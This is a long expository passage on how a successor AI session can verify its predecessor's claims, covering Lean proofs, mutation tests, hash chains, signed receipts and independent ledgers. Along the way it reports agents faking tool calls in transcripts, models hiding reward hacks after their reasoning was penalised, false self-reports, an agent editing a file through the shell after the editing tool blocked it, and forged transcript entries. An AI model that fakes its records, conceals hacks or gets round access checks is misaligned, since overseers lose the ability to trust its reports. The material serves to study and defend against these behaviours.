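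They still needed to check a few other things. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained what people should ask about such a proof, including whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics and whether the code compiles. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the other two questions, which are whether the code proves that particular statement and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

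A small error can make the statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would discover this error because no proof of the false statement could compile. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will compile.

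The code may also prove something other than the paper's main claim. Of 290 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily take "comes with a Lean proof" to mean that the main theorem had been proved in Lean.

The definitions behind a statement matter as much as its wording. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

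The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect. Its formal statement takes two lines and uses definitions that experts had already vetted in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. A current version of nanoda would have rejected it.

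Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that its method can't accept a contradiction. Users must still trust the official kernel, which checked that proof, and the proof's assumption that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler used for con-leche could also cause an error, so the developers wrote a second version in another programming language. The same bug is unlikely to affect both.

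Several people re-ran the Riemann proof independently. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and checking the proof with both the official kernel and nanoda without errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all accepted it.

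*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) includes everything in the test record above. It lists the software versions, the hash of each file, the commands, the exit codes, and the memory and time the checks required. The fastest check took less than four minutes on a large computer.

The records also distinguish a failed check from a check that couldn't finish. The version of con-leche supplied with Lean stopped because it didn't support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland listed this as "declined", not as a rejection. A newer version accepted the proof. Another checker reached its time limit on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A successor re-running tests should make the same distinction, because a test suite's failure to start on its machine is not evidence that the tests fail.

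Few claims in a handoff can meet this standard. Nobody can write a Lean statement that means "Lindqvist approved deleting the old table", for example. But the proof shows that a successor can rely on work it doesn't understand, by an author it doesn't trust, if it can run a good check on the result.

### When the test itself is wrong

Re-running a test doesn't show that it checks the right thing. Suppose the predecessor's test for duplicate orders searches the old table, which never had any. The test will pass every time the successor runs it, even in a clean copy. Agents already cite real test results for claims those results don't support, and an exact re-run would make the results look even more convincing.

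The objection holds for re-running a test unchanged, but the successor can also change the code and check whether the test fails. The simplest way is to run the new test on the commit just before the fix. The duplicates were still there, so a good test should fail. If it passes on both versions, it is no evidence that the fix worked.

Mutation testing extends this idea by introducing many small faults on purpose. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their six repaired tools, for example replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Tests that replayed every step detected none of the changes, while tests that ran the tool live detected 51.

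Most of the missed changes are weak evidence about the tests' quality. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of them, because each recording covered only one input. The other 31 altered details, such as a status label, that the tests were designed to ignore. None of these changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But the 110 show the limit of testing one past mistake, since a tool may block that exact mistake and still allow a slightly different one.

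Some errors survive all of these checks. Shah and Kathrotia note that code can pass its tests and still contain security holes or cause unauthorized side effects. The risk is greater when one session writes both the fix and the test, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both. The Riemann proof was safer partly because other people had written the statement before anyone had a proof. A developer can get some of the same protection by having someone else write the tests before coding starts and preventing the coding agent from editing them.

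A person or another model must still read the tests and compare them with what the user wanted. For example, if a customer places two identical orders a minute apart, the shop has to decide whether the second is a duplicate or a real order, which it can't do by re-running the tests.

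## Signed and hash-chained records

A successor that re-runs a command or replays a trace relies on a record of what the predecessor did. If somebody has changed that record, the successor may repeat the wrong command or never learn about a failed test run. Hashes and signatures can expose such changes with very little overhead. They can show that a record is unaltered and came from whoever holds a particular key, but not that it is complete or true.

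### A four-entry log

A cryptographic hash function produces the file fingerprints described earlier. The widely used SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 64-character hash. Finding two inputs with the same hash should be infeasible, so a file whose hash matches the recorded one is almost certainly unchanged.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

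hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain behaves. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last two digits. Suppose a session ran its 212 tests four times while fixing bugs:

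| Run | Tests passed | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 7 × 0 + 196 = 196 | 96 |
| 2 | 203 | 7 × 96 + 203 = 875 | 75 |
| 3 | 209 | 7 × 75 + 209 = 734 | 34 |
| 4 | 212 | 7 × 34 + 212 = 450 | 50 |

A forger now changes the second entry to 212 to hide its nine failures. A verifier recalculates that entry's hash and gets 84 (from 7 × 96 + 212 = 884), but the log has 75. If the forger changes the stored hash to 84 as well, the second entry passes and the third fails, because its hash should now be 97 instead of 34. Changing that to 97 makes the fourth entry fail, because its hash should now be 91 instead of 50. Once the forger has changed the last hash too, every check passes.

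The toy function would also give an entry of 303 the same hash as 203. SHA-256 has so many possible values that a forger can't realistically find such a match. But it doesn't prevent the first trick, because recalculating a whole chain requires no secret key.

An outside copy of the latest hash would expose a rewritten log. If a colleague had noted "4 entries, latest hash 50" after the fourth run, the rewritten log would not match. The count matters too, because deleting the last two runs leaves a shorter log with no broken links. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but replay can reveal entries missing from the end only if the verifier already has a later hash or a count. The colleague's note can't expose changes made before the colleague wrote it.

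### A working example

Brian Kuan's halo-record is an open-source Python package that keeps this kind of log for AI agents. A developer can wrap an agent with one line of code or use a ready-made adapter, including one for Claude Code. Each tool call, model call, data access or approval becomes one record in a file. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries of the inputs instead of the full inputs. This keeps most private data out of the log, but a successor needs a separate copy of the inputs to read them.

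Before hashing a record, the package converts it to a standard form. Otherwise, two programs could write the same data with the fields in a different order and get different hashes. The first record's previous hash is 64 zeros. `halo verify` recalculates every hash and checks every link.

The package's documentation warns that an operator can delete "the bad day" and re-seal the chain. Another command, `halo anchor`, therefore gives a witness the number of records and the latest hash. A witness that the operator runs can reassure the operator but not a customer. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), Kuan described the adopters so far as mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

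Signed and hash-chained agent logs have no settled standard. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, cites seven other drafts for signed or chained agent records. Another IETF draft treats even the service that stores the log as untrusted and has independent witnesses countersign the log's checkpoints.

Inside one company, the witness could be as simple as a database that the agent can't change, where the harness writes the count and latest hash. That would protect the log from the agent, but not from an administrator who controls both the log and the database.

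### The Agent Flight Recorder

To check one entry in a hash chain against an outside copy of the latest hash, a verifier needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four entries, the software hashes each one separately to get a, b, c and d, then combines them in pairs:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Someone who has the root can verify the second entry using only that entry and the hashes a and H(c ‖ d). This takes two hashes for four entries, about 10 for a thousand, and about 20 for a million. The verifier doesn't need to see the other entries, which may contain private data.

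*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and outside checkpoints. The recorder stores eight kinds of information about each event: the action the model proposed, any policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the model had used, which software versions were loaded, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it.

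The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over every hundred. It then links each tree's root Mₜ to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version detected.

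| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle trees detected these changes because the recorder had already stored a hash of each event in the batch. Forking means showing different verifiers different histories that share a beginning. Each history is consistent by itself, so only a comparison with the published roots revealed the fork.

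There were no false alarms. But the edits and deletions evidently left the later hashes unchanged, since the chain-only version would not have caught a forger who recalculated them, as in the toy example. The results confirm that the software works as designed but don't show that it can withstand a determined attacker.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare and sign the root for publication. In a smaller check on 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. Publishing a root for every hundred events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

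An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite every entry made since the last published root. At one event per second and a hundred events per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of entries. Entries written after the takeover can't be trusted. The recorder also isn't designed to guarantee that every event reaches it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when two organizations are in dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. Most successor sessions run at the same company as their predecessors, so they don't need a blockchain.

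Even without the blockchain, the fixed fields make the log easier to search. In an invented security incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the policy field returned only that one.

### Receipts for tool calls

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature, and verification fails if the message has changed. If a harness signed every entry in the four-run log, the forger could still recalculate the hashes but couldn't produce matching signatures.

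A simpler method, HMAC, uses one secret key to create and check signatures. This is faster, but anyone who has the key to check a signature can also forge one. The harness should therefore keep the key and check signatures at the successor's request.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that uses HMAC to catch agents that misreport their tool calls. Its runtime (the part of the harness that carries out tool calls) creates a receipt for each call, signs it with a key the model never sees, and gives the model the output and the receipt's ID. The model then cites a receipt in its answer for each claim based on a tool call.

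Each receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts such as senders or prices, and the time and duration of the call. Suppose a search for emails from Alice returns three results. The software can check the agent's report as follows:

- **Invented call:** the agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist.
- **Omitted call:** a receipt exists, but the agent's report never refers to it.
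- **Wrong count:** the agent reports five emails, but the receipt records three.
- **False absence:** the agent reports finding nothing, but the receipt records three results.

Agents make many calls that don't need mentioning, so an omitted call isn't necessarily a problem. But a failed test run that goes unmentioned is worth checking.

The paper is inconsistent about what the signature covers. According to the text, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula includes only the ID, tool name, input hash, output hash and time. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change the count from three to five without invalidating the signature. A verifier with the original output could detect the change by checking the output against its signed hash and recounting the results, but signing every field would be simpler.

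Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error, with 200 of each type.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
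| Source never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the correct scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but these rates would average 87% if the six types were equally common. The best alternative tested, a small classifier that looked for signs of error in the response, had a detection rate of 68%.

The test did not include omitted calls. The inserted errors were also more clear-cut than many real ones, such as a misleading paraphrase of a correct result.

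For a handoff, the harness would have to keep the outputs as well as the receipts. A receipt for the command `pytest` contains only a hash of the test output. The successor can check the saved output against that hash to confirm that the tool returned it, and then read how many tests passed.

### Who holds the key

In Basu's system, the company running the agent also controls the key, so the receipts offer no protection against that company. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service the agent calls sign instead. A payment company, for example, would sign a record of the request it received and the result it returned, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log.

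| Who signs | What the signature can prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | An outsider changing the record unnoticed | The agent signing a false account of its own work |
| The harness | The model inventing a tool call | The company that runs the harness forging a record |
| The called service | The agent or its operator forging a record | The service signing a false record |

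The deployment service could sign a receipt stating the version number, the server and the time. This would be the best evidence for claim (b) in the migration note, that the fix is live on the staging server. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, and that an agent can avoid leaving one by not calling the service.

### What a signed build statement asserts

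Software publishers already use signed statements on a large scale. A developer who installs a package usually can't see how it was built, much as a successor session can't see how its predecessor produced a file. The publisher can attach an attestation, which is a signed statement about the package. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a common format for these statements. Its main parts are a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them.

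SLSA, a specification for securing software builds, defines what one kind of predicate should contain. The statement is a claim that a particular build service produced a file with a given hash, using a particular process and inputs, such as a specific version of the source code. It doesn't cover whether the code is safe or does what its authors intended. SLSA's *Software attestations* specifies that the signature identifies whoever created the attestation.

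SLSA's *Build* describes three levels of assurance. At level 1, a statement exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key inaccessible to the steps it runs and prevent one run from influencing another.

Sigstore makes signing easier because developers don't have to look after a long-lived key. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains, a developer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the certificate names the repository, the automated workflow, and the branch or tag it ran from.

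The person or program installing the package must do the checking. SLSA recommends verifying the signature, confirming that the builder is on a list of trusted builders, and comparing the stated build details with the expected ones. Without the last two steps, an installer might accept a package that an attacker built from their own repository and properly signed.

All three checks can still miss an attack if the build can reach the signing key. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from the TanStack project, all with valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers got their code into the project's real release process and took the temporary credential it used for signing. The attestations correctly named the builder, repository and workflow. A level 3 service would have blocked this attack. New packages had also appeared even though both release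 runs ended in failure, which was a clue outside the attestations.

The same lesson applies to agents. If a session can read the key used to sign its work, an attacker who takes control of the session can sign anything with it.

Signed statements can still help after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they let responders trace malicious activity in the Ultralytics project. Santos-Grueiro (2026) reports in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that two of the malicious versions came through the project's own workflow, and that attackers uploaded two more with an access token that nobody had revoked.

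### More signing than checking

Publishers sign Python packages much more often than they used to. In 2016, only about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, listed a signature, according to research cited in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI's official publishing workflow now creates attestations by default, which is likely one reason for the increase.

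Santos-Grueiro found signed build statements on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These figures cover only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, which excludes abandoned projects. On RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, about 6% of sampled releases had comparable signatures.

Much less is known about how many users verify signatures. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used its signature-checking feature, Content Trust. Users had to turn the feature on, and Docker is now retiring it. The figure doesn't cover newer tools, and nobody appears to have measured the overall share of installations that check a signature.

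Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that enable an optional check in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The check refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. In a test, it blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures. Of the repositories that use the check, 994 make an exception for that fix.

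The check flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases in reconstructions of real attacks. It can't flag an attack on a package that never had signed releases. It also tests only whether evidence is present, so attackers could have avoided detection in 15 of the 17 cases by adding their own evidence.

The harness should verify signatures automatically before a session starts, because a successor that has to remember to run the check may rarely do so. Some unsigned work will still be legitimate. If a colleague corrects the migration note by hand, for example, the missing signature is a reason to ask who made the change rather than to discard it.

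### When both sessions run the same model

Unlike a human signer, a model has nowhere private to keep a signing key, so a valid signature would not show which session wrote a note. The predecessor and successor are often copies of one model. If the key were in the weights, every copy would have it, including those that other customers run. If it were in the context, anything that could read the transcript could copy it. A successor that inherited the key could rewrite its predecessor's note and sign it again.

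The harness can make that distinction because it tracks which session is running. It can sign a statement that session 14 wrote a file with a given hash at 16:20. The key has to be kept where the agent's commands can't reach it, such as in a separate signing service. An agent that can run commands can often read files and settings on its own machine, so a key stored there would be as exposed as TanStack's credential was. The signing service should sign only what the harness itself observed, because if it signed whatever text the agent sent, the agent could get a signature on a false statement without ever seeing the key.

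A successor that verifies the signature learns that the harness attributed the note to session 14 and that the text hasn't changed. It shouldn't trust the note more just because the same model wrote it. Copies of a model have the same training and may make the same mistakes, so a successor could find its predecessor's misreading of a deployment message convincing.

Claim (d), that Maria Lindqvist approved deleting the old table, requires Lindqvist's own signature. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Lindqvist could sign a request that names the table, and the harness could verify her signature before letting any session run the delete command.

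## Why an unaltered record can still be incomplete or false

A successor can verify every hash and signature in its predecessor's log and still be misled, because the log may omit an action or preserve a false statement. Whether a log is complete depends on who writes it and what that writer can observe.

### What a claim has to specify

Professional auditors don't accept a job until they know which criteria apply and whether they can get the evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts this rule to AI agents. The main example is an invented firm that states "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Before anyone can check this, the firm has to specify four things:

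- **The policy and its version.** Version 3 of the firm's email policy requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.
- **The actions and period.** The claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026.
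- **The records and who writes them.** The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records the deliveries.
- **The decision rule.** The firm and its auditor agree in advance which evidence leads to which verdict.

The resulting claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents at once. There are three possible verdicts:

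| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The records cover every email in scope, and each one complied | Every delivery in a complete gateway log matches a grant |
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one email broke the policy | The agent sent an email, and a complete grant log has no grant for it |
| Undecidable | The evidence establishes neither | The server has lost its grant log for the hour in question |

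In the third example, the auditor should report which record is missing, so that the firm knows what to keep next time. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's central result is a short proof that an agent's own log can't establish that every action it took was authorized. Suppose the log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, and both had valid grants. An agent that sent only those two could produce the same log as one that also sent *c* without a grant and left it out.

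The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same result for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". In general, if a log would be the same whether or not someone had left out a violation, it can't support the claim that there were none.

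Signing the log doesn't change this, because the signatures on *a* and *b* are valid in both histories. Giving the latest hash to an outside party doesn't help either, because the agent left *c* out from the start.

The proof uses a strict standard that allows no wrong verdicts. A successor with limited time might reasonably accept some risk. If a harness had dropped only one action in ten thousand in the past, an action's absence from its log would be good evidence that the action didn't happen. But the only way to learn that rate is to compare the log with another record.

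### Why one exception is enough

Refuting a claim of this kind takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the mail gateway recorded *c* as the agent's email and a complete grant log has no grant for it, the claim is false, even if all other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation.

The outside record also has to show who acted. In one of Zhao's cases, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email can't be judged until another record shows which program sent it.

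The proofs assume that the outside writer is accurate and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. They also establish only necessary conditions. A gateway provides full coverage only if no email can bypass it. Zhao made up the records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real agents.

### Applying the rule to the staging server

Claim (b) in the migration note, "the fix for the duplicate orders is live on the staging server", leaves most of this unspecified. The predecessor could instead have written that at 16:20 on 3 November the staging server was running a version that included commit 7c41e0b. The deployment list or the server's own version report would support that claim if it showed that the running version included the commit, and contradict it if it showed otherwise. If the successor could get neither record, it could not determine whether the claim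 was true.

Suppose the harness's log contains the deployment command and the reply "deployment accepted". The server may then have installed the new version, or the installation may have failed a minute later and left the old version running. The log is the same in both cases, so it can't support the claim that the new version is running, but the server's version report can distinguish them.

The claim concerns one server at one moment, so a single reliable observation can confirm or refute it. If the predecessor had instead written "I changed nothing else on the staging server", one deployment record showing another change by the agent would refute the statement. Supporting it would take records covering every way to change the server, including direct logins, which the deployment system does not record.

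The time matters too. If a colleague installed a version without the fix at 17:00, the claim about 16:20 would still be true. The original note's "is live" would be stale, meaning it was true when written but no longer is.

### A log kept outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then modified the agent's harness to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second log kept outside the harness exposed the omission or fabrication every time.

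The researchers called the second log a ledger. A separate process used it to record every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't write to the ledger. Software then compared the two logs. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log had been fabricated or rewritten.

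In the 28-run test, the researchers knew in advance what was false. They also tried the method on records that the software had to judge one at a time, with no original for comparison. Each altered record had one entry removed, changed or added.

| Records | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
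| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second row, for the GPT-5.5 runs, is the better evidence because the researchers fixed the software's whole list of exemptions before the first run. The software needs this list because harnesses legitimately add some text of their own to a log. The researchers wrote part of the list for the DeepSeek records after seeing them, and without those additions the software would have wrongly flagged 37 clean records instead of one.

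The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 GPT-5.5 runs. Everything in those logs was true, but a reader could not tell from them that replies were missing. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

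Most developers have no second log to compare. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three each write their own append-only log. Claude Code was not in the sample because its source code isn't public.

### When the log and the ledger are both wrong

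A harness can also give the model false results, so a predecessor could write its note in good faith and still report passing tests that never passed. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a program change failing test results to passing ones before they reached either the model or the harness's log. The ledger recorded the false results too, because half of it tracked traffic to the model. The other half tracked programs and had recorded the test's exit code. That half exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

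This check doesn't cover the last tool output of a run. The model never receives that output, so the ledger contains only the program's exit code, and someone could rewrite the output's text unnoticed.

A ledger also can't show that what the model wrote is true. If a model reads three test failures and then writes "all tests pass", the log and the ledger will both contain that sentence. To find the error, the successor has to compare the sentence with the test output, which the ledger preserves in a copy the harness couldn't edit.

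The experiment's tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, and the 28-run test used only one harness. An agent that works for a week across several machines has more ways to take actions that a ledger doesn't record.

### Transcripts that nobody checks on resume

Some harnesses reload their own logs when they resume a session, so a false entry can carry over into the next session. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI by putting a forged entry in a saved transcript. On resume, all three coding tools loaded the entry as a message from the user, without checking its integrity.

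The agent can often write to that transcript, because it normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. The tools' access checks don't reliably prevent this. In the tests, the agent could use the shell to make a file change that the file-editing tool had blocked.

In the migration, a forged line such as "Maria approved deleting the old table" would look to the resumed session as if the user had typed it. Labels showing which statements came from the user wouldn't help if software assigned them by the sender's role, because the forged entry has the user's role. But if the harness signed each entry with a key the agent couldn't access, it could refuse to load any entry with a missing or invalid signature.

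Li and colleagues also found that a record can be false even if nobody has forged it. When an agent stops a background task, it may receive confirmation that the task has stopped while the underlying process keeps running, because the task's ID refers only to a wrapper around that process. A successor that trusted this confirmation could start a second copy of a job that was still moving orders.

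These tests show what the tools will accept but don't measure how often anyone exploits it. Agents have, however, tampered with transcripts outside such tests. Smyth and colleagues cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, as described by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

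### What happens when training penalizes admissions

Training can also make a model's written account less informative. Google found evidence of this after an accident described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut the designers didn't intend) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

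Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

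In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, but the run was small and not part of any production model.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes. That figure doesn't measure how the exposure affected the model.

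Handoff notes, unlike reasoning, are meant to inform a reader, so developers have good reason to grade them. A grader that gives tidy notes higher scores could create the same pressure. If the note "three tests fail and I don't know why" scores lower than a clean summary, the model can raise its score by fixing the tests or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving it out is easier. This is an inference from Google's result, which didn't involve notes. Smyth and colleagues suspect a similar effect on final reports. They point out that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

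Some graders reward a tidy but empty note more than others do. Yang and colleagues describe a program that imitates tool outputs for training. It got better scores from a judging model by adding assurances of success, although its imitations were no more accurate. In another study they cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so at least some graders rarely reward crude persuasion.

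The pressure also depends on what the reward encourages. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that don't. In a task that required tracking coin flips, a length penalty made a model abbreviate its reasoning until readers could no longer follow it. A strict reward for short notes could similarly lead a model to omit the caveats that its successor needs.

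### Rewarding notes that match the trace

Developers could instead reward a note for agreeing with the trace, including when it accurately admits failure. To see the incentive this would change, suppose an agent fails at 30% of its jobs, and a grader that reads only the note gives 1 point for reporting success and 0.6 for clearly admitting failure. An agent that always reports success averages 1 point, while an honest one averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

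Now suppose the grader checks the trace and gives no points when it catches a false report of success. If it catches 87% of them, about the share of unfaithful claims that FaithDetector caught, a false report scores 0.13 points on average. An honest admission still scores 0.6, and it would have the higher average score as long as the grader caught more than 40% of false reports.

This works only if honest admissions earn some reward. Otherwise, a false report would have a higher expected reward than an honest one whenever it had any chance of going undetected. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), which describes training tasks with signed records, gives all-or-nothing rewards by default, but it also releases the components of each reward separately so a developer can give partial credit for an honest report on unfinished work.

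Those rewards depend on what the agent did, not on how its output looks. The software checks a report about tests against a signed exit code and a sealed re-run, and ignores the agent's terminal output. In another task, some agents opened a `.env` file by searching its whole directory, so the file's name never appeared in the command. Some of them also filtered the file out of the results. A rule that searched commands for the name would have missed this, but the operating system had recorded the file being opened.

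An automatic check can also be wrong, for instance if it reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for grading open-ended office work, therefore tests each check on labeled examples before using it to train an agent. Every result includes its evidence, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail".

The reward has to cover omissions as well as false statements, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score with a note that contains only one safe fact. A grader with the trace can look for failed tests and skipped steps that the note should have mentioned. The agent must not be able to edit the trace, or training may teach it to fake tool calls. The grader also needs the trace itself rather than a summary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a reward based on a logged summary can give credit for work that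 the agent never did.

### Cost, privacy and ways around the record

An independent record costs money to run, can expose private data, and may miss actions that bypass it. Storage costs seem manageable. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. The mechanism needed about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. A company would probably spend more on staff to maintain the system and investigate mismatches than on storage.

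Privacy is a harder problem, because a full ledger of model traffic contains every customer record the agent read. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For claim (b), those fields are the version, the server and the time, which a deployment system would normally record. But a narrow record is less likely to reveal unexpected problems. The researchers found SWE-agent's dropped replies only because their ledger kept everything.

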